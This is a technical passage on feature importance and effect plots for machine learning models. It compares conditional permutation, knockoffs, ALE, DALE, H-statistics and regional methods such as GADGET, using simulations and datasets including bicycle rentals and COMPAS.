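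Other schemes draw new values from a model of the conditional distribution. Knockoffs, which come from work on feature selection, are synthetic columns that relate to the other features as the original column does but are built without using the outcome. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, offers knockoffs along with samplers based on normal distributions and on trees. It also implements *relative feature importance*, in which the analyst chooses which features to condition on. The result ranges from ordinary permutation importance, when the analyst conditions on none of them, to the fully conditional score, when the analyst conditions on all the others. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) provides a similar adjustment for random forests, using a threshold to move the score between the two.

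The adjustment exists because its two ends measure different things. Free shuffling measures how much the predictions depend on x1 when the other features stay fixed, while conditional shuffling measures how much they depend on the part of x1 that the other features don't already reveal. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the conditional scores for the true formula in the ten-feature simulation. When the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, their importance drops from 0.167 to 0.033. This puts them below x7, which scores 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls this an underestimate, as would a reader used to regression coefficients.

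The third approach is to remove the feature, train a new model without it, and measure the loss in accuracy. The new model never has to predict for a pregnant man, because it has no pregnancy column. In the running example, the best prediction from x2 alone has a mean squared error of 0.19 for g and 0.27 for f. These are exactly half the conditional scores, because a retrained model predicts the average over the missing feature, while a redrawn value adds random variation of its own. Hooker and colleagues prove that, with squared error and a model equal to the true average outcome, conditional redrawing and the various forms of retraining all estimate the same quantity, up to that factor of 2.

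For a real model the agreement is weaker, because retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Retraining measures whether the learning method can do without the feature, which matters to someone deciding what data to collect. It is much less useful to a validator who has to approve the model already in use.

All of these scores can understate the importance of features that substitute for each other, a weakness that free shuffling of g doesn't have. Dropping either x1 or x2 barely raises the error because the other carries much the same information. A reader of the two scores might therefore discard both features, but the best available prediction would then be the average, with an error of 3.80 for g. Hooker and colleagues say that the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain, since the joint score can't be worked out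 from single-feature scores.

They also compared permutation importance with and without retraining on hourly bicycle rentals, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the usual measure, without retraining, but low when they shuffled it and then retrained the forest. An analyst who kept only the top features under the usual measure might have chosen temperature and discarded the year. The data also contain a "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained forest could use instead, so the low rank isn't evidence that cyclists ignore the weather.

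Retraining does not remove every problem with shuffling. Hooker and colleagues added pure noise features, each correlated at 0.7 with one of ten genuine features, and tested whether the noise improved the predictions. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time. When the comparison model was trained on shuffled noise, false positives were far more common in many settings, especially with many noise features, because shuffling had also broken the noise features' correlation with the genuine ones. With knockoffs, or with draws from the true conditional distribution, the rate was about 5%. They therefore regard redrawing conditionally and then retraining as essentially the gold standard.

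Every remedy needs at least one more model, either of the outcome or of the features, which is why the full title of their paper includes the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that someone then has to check that the extra model is valid.

### Shuffling on a normal scale

Borgonovo and colleagues recently tried to keep shuffled rows realistic by building on a simpler method, which predicts x1 from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. This simpler method stays closer to the data, but it can still produce values outside the possible range. For example, an applicant predicted to be near the upper limit may receive a large positive error from someone else.

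Their repair is to do the shuffling on another scale:

1. Replace each value by its position in its column, and convert the position to the matching value of a standard normal variable.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others on this scale, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units.

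The last step can't produce values outside the observed range, because the lowest position on the normal scale maps back to the lowest value in the data. If a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another, the new rows provably follow the same joint distribution as the old ones. A second version generates knockoffs on the normal scale instead.

In the ten-feature simulation, both versions came close to the true conditional scores for linear regressions and neural networks, and were more variable for forests. But the simulation used a Gaussian copula, so it met the assumption by construction. A third proposal, an index based on accumulated local effects (a curve built from small changes among nearby data points), did worse. One form got the ranking wrong, and the other scored x1 and x2 as if they were unrelated.

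The Boston Housing data set provided a harder test on real data. It gives typical house prices, in thousands of dollars, for 506 areas, with 13 features. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features predicted held-out prices well, with an R² of 0.92. Under free shuffling, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots. This feature scored about 220, well above the limit of 168, which is twice the variance of the prices. The crime rate scored about 95. After shuffling on the normal scale, the two scores fell to 0.72 and 0.65, and highway access and the property-tax rate ranked highest.

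Products of features also make f extrapolate badly, so Hooker and Mentch's good results for linear regression apply only when the model is a plain weighted sum. In the same housing model, combining feature values without regard to their dependence also distorted SHAP values. For one area with a predicted price of 6, the tax rate had a SHAP value of 448, and the calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000.

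The other two models were less affected. The forest did best here, though it had done worst in the simulation. Restricting the shuffling changed its scores very little, probably because a forest averages prices in its training data and can't predict one outside their range. For the neural network, highway access scored about 300% higher under free shuffling than under restricted shuffling, but the same features still ranked highest. The effect of extrapolation thus depends heavily on the model.

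The two remedies also disagreed, though both are meant to estimate the same quantity. With knockoffs, the zoning feature in the linear regression still scored 54, against 0.72 with shuffled errors. Part of the reason may be that this feature is zero in most of the 506 areas, and hundreds of tied values have no natural place on a normal scale. Such a large gap makes it hard to trust either number, even if both are more believable than 220.

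### When strange inputs are the point

Outputs at off-distribution inputs can still be informative, because they show what the model would do if it received such inputs. This sometimes happens, since applicants mistype their debts or lie about them. Someone who declares −2 with a credit file at 2 gets a far higher score from f than from g, and a lender would want to know this before using f. For that purpose, 13.28 is a useful warning of a problem that 0.54 would hide.

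Free shuffling is also better at detecting whether a model uses a feature at all. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the mean squared change under free shuffling is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. The conditional version has no such guarantee. Suppose a model predicts from x1 alone, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Redrawing x1 given x2 returns the same x1 every time, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero. That score would mislead an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues defend the marginal version of Shapley values on similar grounds.

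Hooker and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They say they are interested in what a fitted model reveals about the true relationship, and they set aside the "model audit", which describes the fitted model itself. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues found that free shuffling favoured correlated features only when they were related to the outcome. They argue that whether high scores for mere correlates count as bias depends on the application. In a genetic study, for example, raised scores for a cluster of correlated markers may help to locate the variant that matters.

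*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) concedes that training on strange inputs would produce a different model, so that model's different behavior is no argument against using such inputs to explain the original one. The paper still objects to the reply because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. Far from the data, the output may depend more on the model's state before training than on anything it learned. The disagreement among the 100 networks in the empty corners is consistent with this concern.

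The case for shuffling a feature independently of the others is strongest when the altered inputs could occur and the goal is to learn how this particular model would handle them. The first condition fails when shuffling produces pregnant men, and the second fails when a scientist wants to know what drives the outcome itself. Because these summaries depend on inputs that ordinary accuracy tests never reach, they are also weak evidence about a model whose maker wants to mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the same danger.

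### Curves are harder to repair

Staying with realistic inputs is harder for effect curves than for importance scores. Hooker and colleagues suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible for that row. In the running example, applicant A has a credit file of −1, and plausible declared debts for that file run from about −1.77 to −0.03 (two standard deviations either side of the conditional mean). A's steep rise between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2 would therefore be entirely outside the solid part.

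This helps a reader of individual curves, though it again requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. Hooker and colleagues warn against averaging only the solid parts into a new partial dependence curve, because that curve could show changes due to x2 as effects of x1. For the same reason, Friedman rejected averaging over the cases that really have X1 = x.

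## Conditional averages and accumulated local effects

Friedman's objection has not stopped analysts from averaging over the cases that really have X1 = x, because it is the simplest way to keep an effect curve on realistic inputs. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot:

M1(x) = E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x] = ∫ f(x, x2) p(x2 | x) dx2

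The marginal plot (M plot) averages predictions over the conditional distribution p(x2 | x), whereas partial dependence (PD) averages them over the marginal distribution p(x2), so the M plot's name is confusing. Few rows have exactly X1 = x, so in practice the analyst averages the predictions for rows whose X1 is close to x.

An M plot avoids predictions for impossible cases such as pregnant men, but it mixes the effect of a feature with the effects of its correlates. Suppose a model returns x2, the debt on the credit file, and ignores x1, the declared debt. With a correlation of 0.9, applicants who declare one more unit of debt have 0.9 units more on file on average, so the M plot of x1 has a slope of 0.9 even though the model doesn't use x1. This is also why the average under g had a slope of 1.9. A regression of g's scores on declared debt alone would give the same slope, and statisticians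 call the extra 0.9 *omitted-variable bias*.

In the running example, the slope of the M plot at x is

E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = x] + 0.9 · E[∂f/∂x2 | X1 = x]

The first term is the average effect of a small change in x1 among applicants who declare a value close to x. The second is the effect of x2 multiplied by how fast x2 rises with x1. An M plot shows only the sum of the two terms.

*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a textbook chapter that calls M plots local-dependence profiles, uses a random forest to predict the price per square metre of apartments. The M plot for floor area is steeper than the PD curve, which the chapter attributes to correlated features such as the number of rooms.

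### Taking differences before averaging

Accumulated local effects (ALE) keep the first of those two terms and drop the second. Apley proposed the method in the 2016 paper and developed it with Jingyu Zhu for publication in 2020. The definition is

ALE1(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − c

where the integral runs from about the smallest observed value of x1 up to x, and c is a constant. To estimate it from data:

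1. Divide the range of the feature into bins. Apley puts the edges at quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in a bin, run the model twice, once with the feature at the bin's upper edge and once at its lower edge. Leave the other features alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the one that contains x.
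5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

Applicant C from the earlier table declares 1.2 and has a credit file of 1. If the bin runs from 1 to 1.4, C's difference is f(1.4, 1) − f(1, 1) = 2.56 − 2 = 0.56. The average difference for everyone in that bin is about 0.50, so the ALE curve rises by that amount between 1 and 1.4.

The subtraction in step 2 removes the omitted-variable bias. Both predictions use the same credit file, so any part of the model that involves only the file cancels. Heiß et al. (2026) make the more general point in *SAILS* that a local effect depends only on the model components that involve the chosen feature. An M plot retains the bias because it compares different people at different values of x1, and their files differ too.

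Averaging within bins keeps the inputs realistic, because each row moves only as far as the edges of its own bin. The sum in step 4 turns the local changes into a curve in the units of the prediction. Centring is needed because differences don't determine the curve's overall level. *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot*, a set of teaching slides, explains that the method uses differences instead of the derivative in the definition because derivatives are no use for tree-based models, whose predictions change in jumps.

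Like PD, ALE recovers the components of an additive model up to a vertical shift. But it needs only two predictions per row for each feature, regardless of the number of bins. With 10,000 rows, that is 20,000 predictions per feature, compared with a million for a PD curve with 100 grid values.

### Three curves for the same model

For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)², the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 + 2(x1 − x2). Among applicants who declare x1 = z, the value on file, x2, averages 0.9z, so the derivative averages 1 + 0.2z. Up to a constant, integrating this average gives the ALE curve z + 0.1z², while the M plot is 1.9z + 0.01z².

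| | M plot | ALE | PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of x1 for f, without constants | 1.9x + 0.01x² | x + 0.1x² | x + x² |
| Rise from x1 = 0 to 2, for f | 3.84 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Rise from x1 = 0 to 2, for g | 3.8 | 2 | 2 |
| R² of the summed curves, for f | 0.19 | 0.96 | −0.87 |

All three rises for f are correct answers, but to different questions:

- **3.84** is how much higher the model scores applicants who declare 2 than applicants who declare 0, on average. The files of these two groups differ by 1.8, and most of the rise beyond 2 comes from that. The figure would suit someone who knows only an applicant's declared debt and wants to guess the score.
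- **6** is how much the average score would rise if every applicant's declared debt changed from 0 to 2 and every credit file stayed as it is.
- **2.4** is the total of many small rises. Each is the average effect of declaring slightly more, among applicants who already declare about that much.

The last row of the table shows how closely the average prediction plus both features' centred curves matches f on the actual data. The M plots do badly because each one includes most of the other feature's effect, so adding them counts most of each effect twice. The ALE curves come close to the best additive summary, which reaches 0.98. ALE isn't designed to minimise this error, so it won't always do this well.

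The ALE curve in this example also depends on how strongly the two measures of debt are correlated in the data. At a correlation of zero, it would be x + x², the same as the PD curve. As the correlation rises, large gaps between the two measures become rarer, and the squared term shrinks in the ALE curve but not in the PD curve.

### How Apley and Zhu compared the methods

Apley tested ALE on 200 rows of simulated data, with x1 and x2 spread along a diagonal line and a little noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to each. The outcome was exactly x1 + x2², and the model was a single decision tree with 100 leaves. The ALE curves came close to the true line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. The PD curve for x1 was much too high at small values, because it averaged in predictions from a corner with no data, where the tree overestimated the outcome. The M plots for the two features were nearly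 identical, because each combined the linear effect of x1 with the quadratic effect of x2.

A second test added noise to the outcome and used a neural network with ten hidden units, retrained on 50 fresh data sets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves stayed close to the true effects every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

The results are clear, but "accurate" here means close to the formula that generated the data. The PD curves correctly averaged the predictions of the tree and the networks, including their poor extrapolations. The true formula also had no interactions, and ALE works best in that case.

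On real data, the difference between the methods varied. Apley fitted boosted trees to census records of 30,162 people to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the PD and ALE plots were nearly identical. ALE's main advantage was speed, with each curve taking about 9 seconds, compared with about 9 minutes for PD. In a later set of slides, *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, Apley and Zhu used a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The PD and ALE curves for "feels-like" temperature, which closely tracks actual temperature, were very different. Apley and Zhu say the ALE curve seems to make more sense, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true curve.

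### Choosing the bins

Step 2 still alters rows, and it alters them a lot in a wide bin. If one bin covered the whole range, step 2 would move every row to both extremes, and the estimated rise between them would equal the PD rise. In the running example, a single bin from 0 to 2 gives a rise of about 3.4 for f. Two bins give 2.7, and the rise approaches 2.4 as the bins get narrower.

Narrow bins contain few rows, which makes their averages noisy. In *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, Fritz simulated 100 rows from a model in which the effect of x1 was multiplied by the cube of x2. With 25 bins, each average came from only four rows, and a few unusual values of x2 could distort it badly. Because ALE adds up the bins, an error in one of them shifts the rest of the curve. PD calculates each height separately, so an error in one doesn't shift the others. If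 the model has no interactions, every row in a bin gives the same difference, so narrow bins do no harm.

ALE is even harder to estimate for models that predict in steps, such as trees. One of Fritz's functions returned 10 when x1 was between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 everywhere else. With 20 or 30 bins, the bin edges fell on either side of this interval, where the function was 0, so the ALE curve was flat. Another function had steps that depended on both features. With 50 bins, the estimate for one of the steps was based on only two rows and came out at −3. It would have been −1 if x2 had been slightly higher in one of those rows.

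Fritz concludes that the best number of bins depends on both the model and the data. The software's default is 40, according to Apley's *Package 'ALEPlot'*, though the census curves used 500. A good compromise is harder to find with small data sets, and some later methods vary the width of the bins to suit the data. It is sensible to redraw the curve with several different numbers of bins and distrust any feature that appears in only some of the versions.

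Differential accumulated local effects (DALE; Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) avoid altering rows by replacing the difference in step 2 with the model's derivative at the row's own values, multiplied by the bin width. In the running example, this gives about 2.3 with one bin from 0 to 2 and 2.4 with two bins, so wide bins distort the estimate much less.

DALE is also faster for neural networks, because standard software computes the derivatives for all features in one pass. With 100,000 rows, 100 features and a network of six hidden layers, the usual estimate took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds. Once the derivatives are computed, an analyst can change the bins without running the model again.

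To compare accuracy, Gkolemis and colleagues built a function that behaves mildly near the data and diverges quickly away from them. They measured each curve's error as its mean squared error divided by the variance of the true curve. With five bins, the usual estimate had an error of 0.78, while DALE's was at most 0.1. With 50 bins, both curves were too noisy to be accurate. They designed the function to exaggerate the problem, but they also found it in the bicycle data. For the hour of the day, reducing the number of bins from 200 to 25 changed the usual curve by 0.79 on the same scale and DALE's by 0.03. For the other features, the number of bins made little difference.

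DALE needs a model with useful derivatives, which rules out trees and forests. The proof that it is unbiased also assumes the model is linear in the feature within each bin.

Even very narrow bins can't prevent unrealistic rows when one feature is an exact copy of another, because changing x1 alone by any amount produces a row that the data would never contain. Gkolemis and colleagues and *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* both illustrate ALE with exact copies, and ALE gives sensible answers in those examples because the models are known formulas. A fitted model could match such a formula on every row of data and still have completely different derivatives.

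Categorical features are also difficult because adding up bins "from the lowest" requires an order. Education levels have one, but occupations and loan purposes don't. Fritz notes that Apley's software handles categories with a method that the 2016 paper doesn't describe. In an additive model, the order makes no difference because the intermediate steps cancel. When features interact and are dependent, the difference between "car" and "medical" on an ALE plot can depend on which loan purposes are placed between them.

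### The dispute over interactions

The most serious criticism of ALE concerns interactions between correlated features. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, worked through the formula

f(x1, x2) = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2

where X1 has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and X2 has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The PD curve for x2 is a straight line with slope 0.5, whatever the correlation. The ALE curve is the same line if the features are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, its slope increases from 0.14 at x2 = 40 to 0.86 at x2 = 60, and at −0.9 it decreases from 0.86 to 0.14. So the same formula produces a straight line, a curve that steepens or a curve that flattens, depending on the data.

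This happens because the effect of x2 is −0.5 + 0.1x1, and x1 changes along with x2. Grömping objects that the main effect of x2 now includes part of the interaction. M plots have the same fault, with a quadratic term twice as large. She argues that ALE treats local changes the way M plots treat predictions, and calls ALE plots "defective". Her formula shows that interactions do affect ALE values when the interacting features are correlated, contrary to the description in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023).

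Apley had anticipated the objection in 2016, using the model x1x2 with two standard normal features. The PD curves are flat. The definition of ALE gives ρ(x² − 1)/2 for each feature, where ρ is the correlation. (The 2016 paper gives twice this.) Apley defended the ALE curves on the grounds that a small increase in x1 raises the prediction when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative. If ρ is large, x2 usually has the same sign as x1, so a U-shaped curve is arguably more informative than a flat line. He also thought the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects alone when interactions are strong. Grömping, responding to a later version of the paper, calls the reasoning flawed because it could justify M plots just as well.

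Whether the ALE or the PD curve is right depends on what the curve should represent. If ρ is 0.9, the two ALE curves together reproduce 98% of the variance of x1x2 on the data, and the PD curves reproduce none. That is a strong argument for ALE if the reader wants to know how the model treats realistic cases. Grömping instead judges the curves against the model's formula and counts the product purely as interaction. But when features are dependent, there is no single correct split between main effects and interactions. In the running example, ALE moves −0.9x² from the product term −2x1x2 into the main effect, which nearly cancels the x² that makes the PD curve so misleading about actual applicants.

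Grömping's objection does point to a real drawback, since an ALE curve may not describe any individual. In the running example, its slope near 0 comes from applicants whose files are around 0, and its slope near 2 from applicants whose files are around 1.8. Changing the declared figure from 0 to 2 would raise the score by 6 for someone with a file of 0 and lower it by 1.2 for someone with a file of 1.8. The ALE curve rises by 2.4 over the same range because it combines slopes from both groups and from everyone between them. No applicant's own curve has the same shape as the ALE curve, because each one contains a full x² term and the ALE curve contains only 0.1x².

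Apley and Zhu don't mention Grömping in their slides, but they warn against the same misreading, which is to treat an ALE curve as the expected response when one feature varies over its whole range and the others stay fixed. The curve should be read locally, because the slope at each point is the average change in the prediction across a small bin. This answers part of the criticism, since the slopes are correct averages for the people they describe. But most readers compare the curve's height at two distant points, and that comparison has no simple meaning when features interact.

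Zhu and Apley have since proposed an importance score that keeps the individual differences. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* accumulates local effects along many separate paths through the data, without averaging them first, and measures the total variance of the resulting curves. Comparing this with the variance of the ordinary ALE curve shows how much the average leaves out. In a related comparison in the slides, "working day" ranked second of the 11 features in the bicycle model by total effect but last by main effect, so an analyst who looked only at its ALE curve would have dismissed it.

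Grömping recommends drawing PD curves together with the individual curves and the actual predictions. For strongly correlated features, she suggests a separate PD curve for each range of the correlated feature, drawn only over values that occur in that range. She accepts that ordinary PD curves have a severe extrapolation problem with flexible models. For example, in one of her own simulations, a random forest learned her formula from data with a correlation of −0.9, and the PD curve was almost flat. The ALE curve had roughly the right slope in the middle of the range, but neither curve was right at the edges.

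Drawing both curves is therefore worthwhile. In the apartment example they were parallel, which the textbook chapter takes as a sign that floor area doesn't interact with the other features in that model. If the curves diverge, the cause could be an interaction or poor extrapolation, and the two curves alone aren't enough to tell which.

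## Interactions that averaging hides

An effect curve can be an exact average, over features that are completely independent, and still describe nobody in the data. For example, let X1 be standard normal, let X2 be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X1, and take the model

m(x1, x2) = x1 · x2

A risk score might rise with loan length for one type of loan and fall with it for another, as in the model f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, where x1 is loan length and x2 is +1 for half the loans and −1 for the other half. The partial dependence (PD) of x1 is x1 · E[X2] = 0, a flat line, but each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which follows one row as x1 varies, has a slope of +1 or −1. Changing x1 from 0 to 2 raises half the scores by 2 and lowers the other half by 2.

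The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve is flat too, because the slopes average zero at every value of x1. But the permutation importance of x1 is 2, the same as in g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, where the PD curve rises steadily. A feature with high importance and a flat curve is therefore worth checking for interactions.

Averaging different individual effects can produce a curve that represents few of the individuals, a problem that *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) calls *aggregation bias*. Goldstein and colleagues found an example when they modelled the symptom scores of 156 patients in a depression trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but for individual patients the predicted difference between the treatments ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted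 that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

### The spread of the individual curves

ICE curves differ in both height and shape, but only the differences in shape indicate an interaction. Analysts therefore centre the curves, either by making them all start at the same point or by subtracting each curve's own mean.

The choice of centring affects where the curves seem to differ. For the running example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)², subtracting each curve's mean turns the curve for row i into x + x² − 1 − 2x·x2_i. The standard deviation across rows is then 2|x|, which is 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slopes of the curves, which for f have a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, so the interaction is equally strong throughout the range. A reader who saw only the centred curves might wrongly conclude that it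 vanishes in the middle.

A spread in the curves proves that the model contains an interaction, but the model may have learned it from noise. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues fit an additive model, scramble its errors to create artificial outcomes, and retrain the original type of model on them. They do this 19 times and hide the real plot among the artificial ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The real plot stood out in the depression data, but in a model of wine ratings, the real plot for acidity was easy to confuse with one of the others.

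### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a number that measures the interaction between two features. It compares the two-feature partial dependence, PD12, with the sum of the one-feature curves:

H² = Σ [PD12(x1, x2) − PD1(x1) − PD2(x2)]² / Σ PD12(x1, x2)²

The sums run over the rows of the data, and each function is centred to average zero. PD12 is the average prediction when both features have fixed values, so in a model with only two features it is the model's output. H² is the share of PD12's variance that the two PD curves do not reproduce. In the product example both curves are zero, so H² = 1.

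| Model and data | H² | Share of variance that no additive function can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| m, independent features | 1 | 1 |
| f, independent features | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| f, correlation 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| g, any correlation | 0 | 0 |

The two columns agree when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, H² for f is 1.87, although a share cannot exceed 1. This value is one minus the R² of −0.87 of the summed PD curves on the same data.

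Correlation can also lower H². In a simulation in the REPID paper, x2 had equally strong interactions with x1 and x3, but when x1 and x2 had a correlation of about 0.9, H² was lower for that pair. The interaction and the correlation were both positive, so the correlation increased the variance in the denominator.

H² can also mislead when features are uncorrelated, because it measures an interaction relative to the pair's combined effect. If the model were 0.001 · x1 · x2 plus large effects of other features, H² for x1 and x2 would still be 1. Friedman and Popescu point out that a high value need not mean an influential interaction, and suggest dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions to measure influence. In the REPID simulation, reducing the main effect of x1 to a tenth of its size raised H² for x1 and x2, although their interaction had not changed.

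Friedman and Popescu also warn that an accurate model can contain interactions that the true function lacks, especially when features are correlated. Like Goldstein and colleagues, they retrain the model on artificial data without interactions to see how large H² gets by chance. In their test, with 5,000 rows and 100 features, this method correctly separated the five interacting features from the next five, which had no interactions.

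### One curve per region

H² measures the strength of an interaction but doesn't show how the interaction changes the curve. Regional methods show this by splitting the data into groups and drawing a separate curve for each. In the product example, splitting the rows by their value of x2 gives one line with slope +1 and another with slope −1, and each line describes every row in its group exactly.

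REPID uses a decision tree to split the rows into groups on other features, so that the centred ICE curves within each group are as similar as possible. The REPID paper applies this to a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. The overall PD curve for age falls until about 20 and then flattens. After the tree splits mainly on sex, passenger class and fare, the curves for men in the middle and lower classes fall steeply until age 20 to 30, while those for women with expensive tickets or in the higher classes stay high at every age.

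REPID works only with PD and handles one feature at a time, so each feature gets its own set of regions. Herbinger and colleagues removed both limits in GADGET, a framework that can find one set of regions for several features and also use ALE or SHAP.

### How GADGET finds the regions

GADGET starts from a *local effect*, e_i(x), which describes the chosen feature's effect on row i at the value x. This effect must satisfy *local decomposability*, which means it contains only the feature's main effect and its interactions with the other features of row i. A raw ICE curve doesn't satisfy this condition. For f, the curve of x1 contains x2_i + x2_i², which doesn't depend on x1. Subtracting the curve's mean removes that part.

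The procedure is then:

1. Choose the features to explain and the features on which the tree may split. The two sets can be the same.
2. For a region A and a value x, add up the squared distances between the local effects and their average in the region: L(A, x) = Σ [e_i(x) − ē_A(x)]². The main effect is the same for every row, so it cancels, and only interactions contribute.
3. Add L(A, x) over a grid of values of x to get the region's risk, R(A).
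4. Try every permitted split of the region. For each one, add the risks of the two parts over all the features to explain, and keep the split with the smallest total.
5. Repeat within each part until a stopping rule applies.

Herbinger and colleagues limit the depth of the tree and the size of a region, and they require each new split to achieve at least a fraction γ of the previous split's reduction in risk. They recommend a depth of 3 to 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25. They report the result as an R², the share of the original risk that the regions have removed.

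In the product example, one split on x2 brings the risk for x1 to zero, so R² is 1. The interaction in f is harder to remove because it changes smoothly with x2. If the features are independent, splitting at x2 = 0 removes 64% of the risk for x1, and splitting into four regions removes 88%. With two regions, the curve between x1 = 0 and x1 = 2 rises by about 9.2 where x2 is negative and about 2.8 where it is positive, compared with 6 overall.

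For ALE, the local effects are the changes in prediction within each bin, and GADGET compares only rows in the same bin. For SHAP, they are the Shapley values, which divide an interaction equally among the features involved, so in the product example x1 gets slopes of only +0.5 and −0.5. If the software recalculates the Shapley values within each region after the split, the slopes become +1 and −1, but this can take a lot of computation.

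### Choosing the features to split

With many features, the tree can split on false interactions. Herbinger and colleagues therefore screen the features first, with a permutation procedure called PINT. PINT shuffles the outcome column, retrains the model and calculates each feature's risk. Shuffling removes any real effects but preserves the dependence between features. After 100 or 200 repetitions, a feature passes if its risk in the model trained on the original data exceeds about 95% of the shuffled values.

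In one simulation, x1 and x2 interacted, x3 was a close copy of x2, and x4 was irrelevant. With screening, GADGET split only on x1 and x2. Without screening, it also split on x3 and sometimes on x4.

PINT can fail when a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one. Herbinger and colleagues built a case where the outcome depended on x1 · exp(x2), and x3 was almost exactly equal to exp(x2). The model tended to learn the simpler product x1 · x3, and PINT selected x3 more often than the intended 5% of the time. Selecting x3 is an error about the process that produced the data, but an auditor would still want to know that the model uses x3.

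### Which curve to split

Two other simulations compare the versions of GADGET. In the first, the slope of x1 was 3 when x3 was positive and −3 otherwise, so the tree should split on x3. Every version did so in all 30 repetitions when the correlation between x1 and x3 was at most 0.7. When the correlation was 0.9 and the model was a neural network, the PD version split first on the wrong feature in 30% of repetitions and the SHAP version in 3%, while the ALE version always chose x3. The PD version made these errors because it grouped curves that extended far outside the data.

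The second simulation had independent features and five true regions, some of which depended on three features at once. With boosted trees as the model, the PD version and the recalculated SHAP version typically found five regions. The ALE version typically found seven, and once found 15. SHAP without recalculation usually stopped after the first split, because it gives less weight to interactions among many features. ALE thus seems the safest choice when features are strongly correlated, although it produces some unnecessary regions.

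### Bicycles and defendants

Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 10 features. They used ALE because several features are correlated. Only the hour and whether it was a working day passed the screening, and GADGET split once, on working day. Rentals peak at the rush hours and dip around midday on working days, and the pattern is the opposite on other days, so the overall curve for the hour shows neither pattern properly.

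The split reduced the two features' combined risk by 88%. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because every row in a region now has the same value of "working day", so that feature's own risk automatically falls to zero. The curves for the hour still varied noticeably on working days. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, a second split reduced the remaining variation for the hour by a further 15%.

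*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a type of model that consists entirely of regional curves and finds its regions with GADGET's measure of risk. In the paper's version of the bicycle data, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

The other example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained their own model on its ratings of 3,373 defendants, using age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. The overall PD plots showed only slightly higher predicted risk for African-American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. Splitting the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes reduced GADGET's risk measure by 86%. The differences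 by ethnicity and gender were small in two of the four resulting regions, but larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few.

An auditor who saw only the overall plots would have missed this. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias, but they note that their results don't support definite conclusions about COMPAS itself. Part of the pattern may come from measuring risk as a probability. The two regions with small differences are older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many. Their predicted risks are probably near the bottom and top of the scale, respectively, which leaves little room for a difference.

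### Adding the spread to an ALE curve

Sometimes readers only need to know that the average hides something. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) adds a band to the ALE curve that shows the standard deviation of the local slopes. In the paper's first example, the slope of x2 is 5 when x3 is positive and −5 otherwise. The ALE curve is flat, but the band widens along the lines 5x and −5x. For f at a correlation of 0.9, the slopes among applicants with the same declared debt have a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 2 across all the ICE curves, because RHALE uses only realistic rows.

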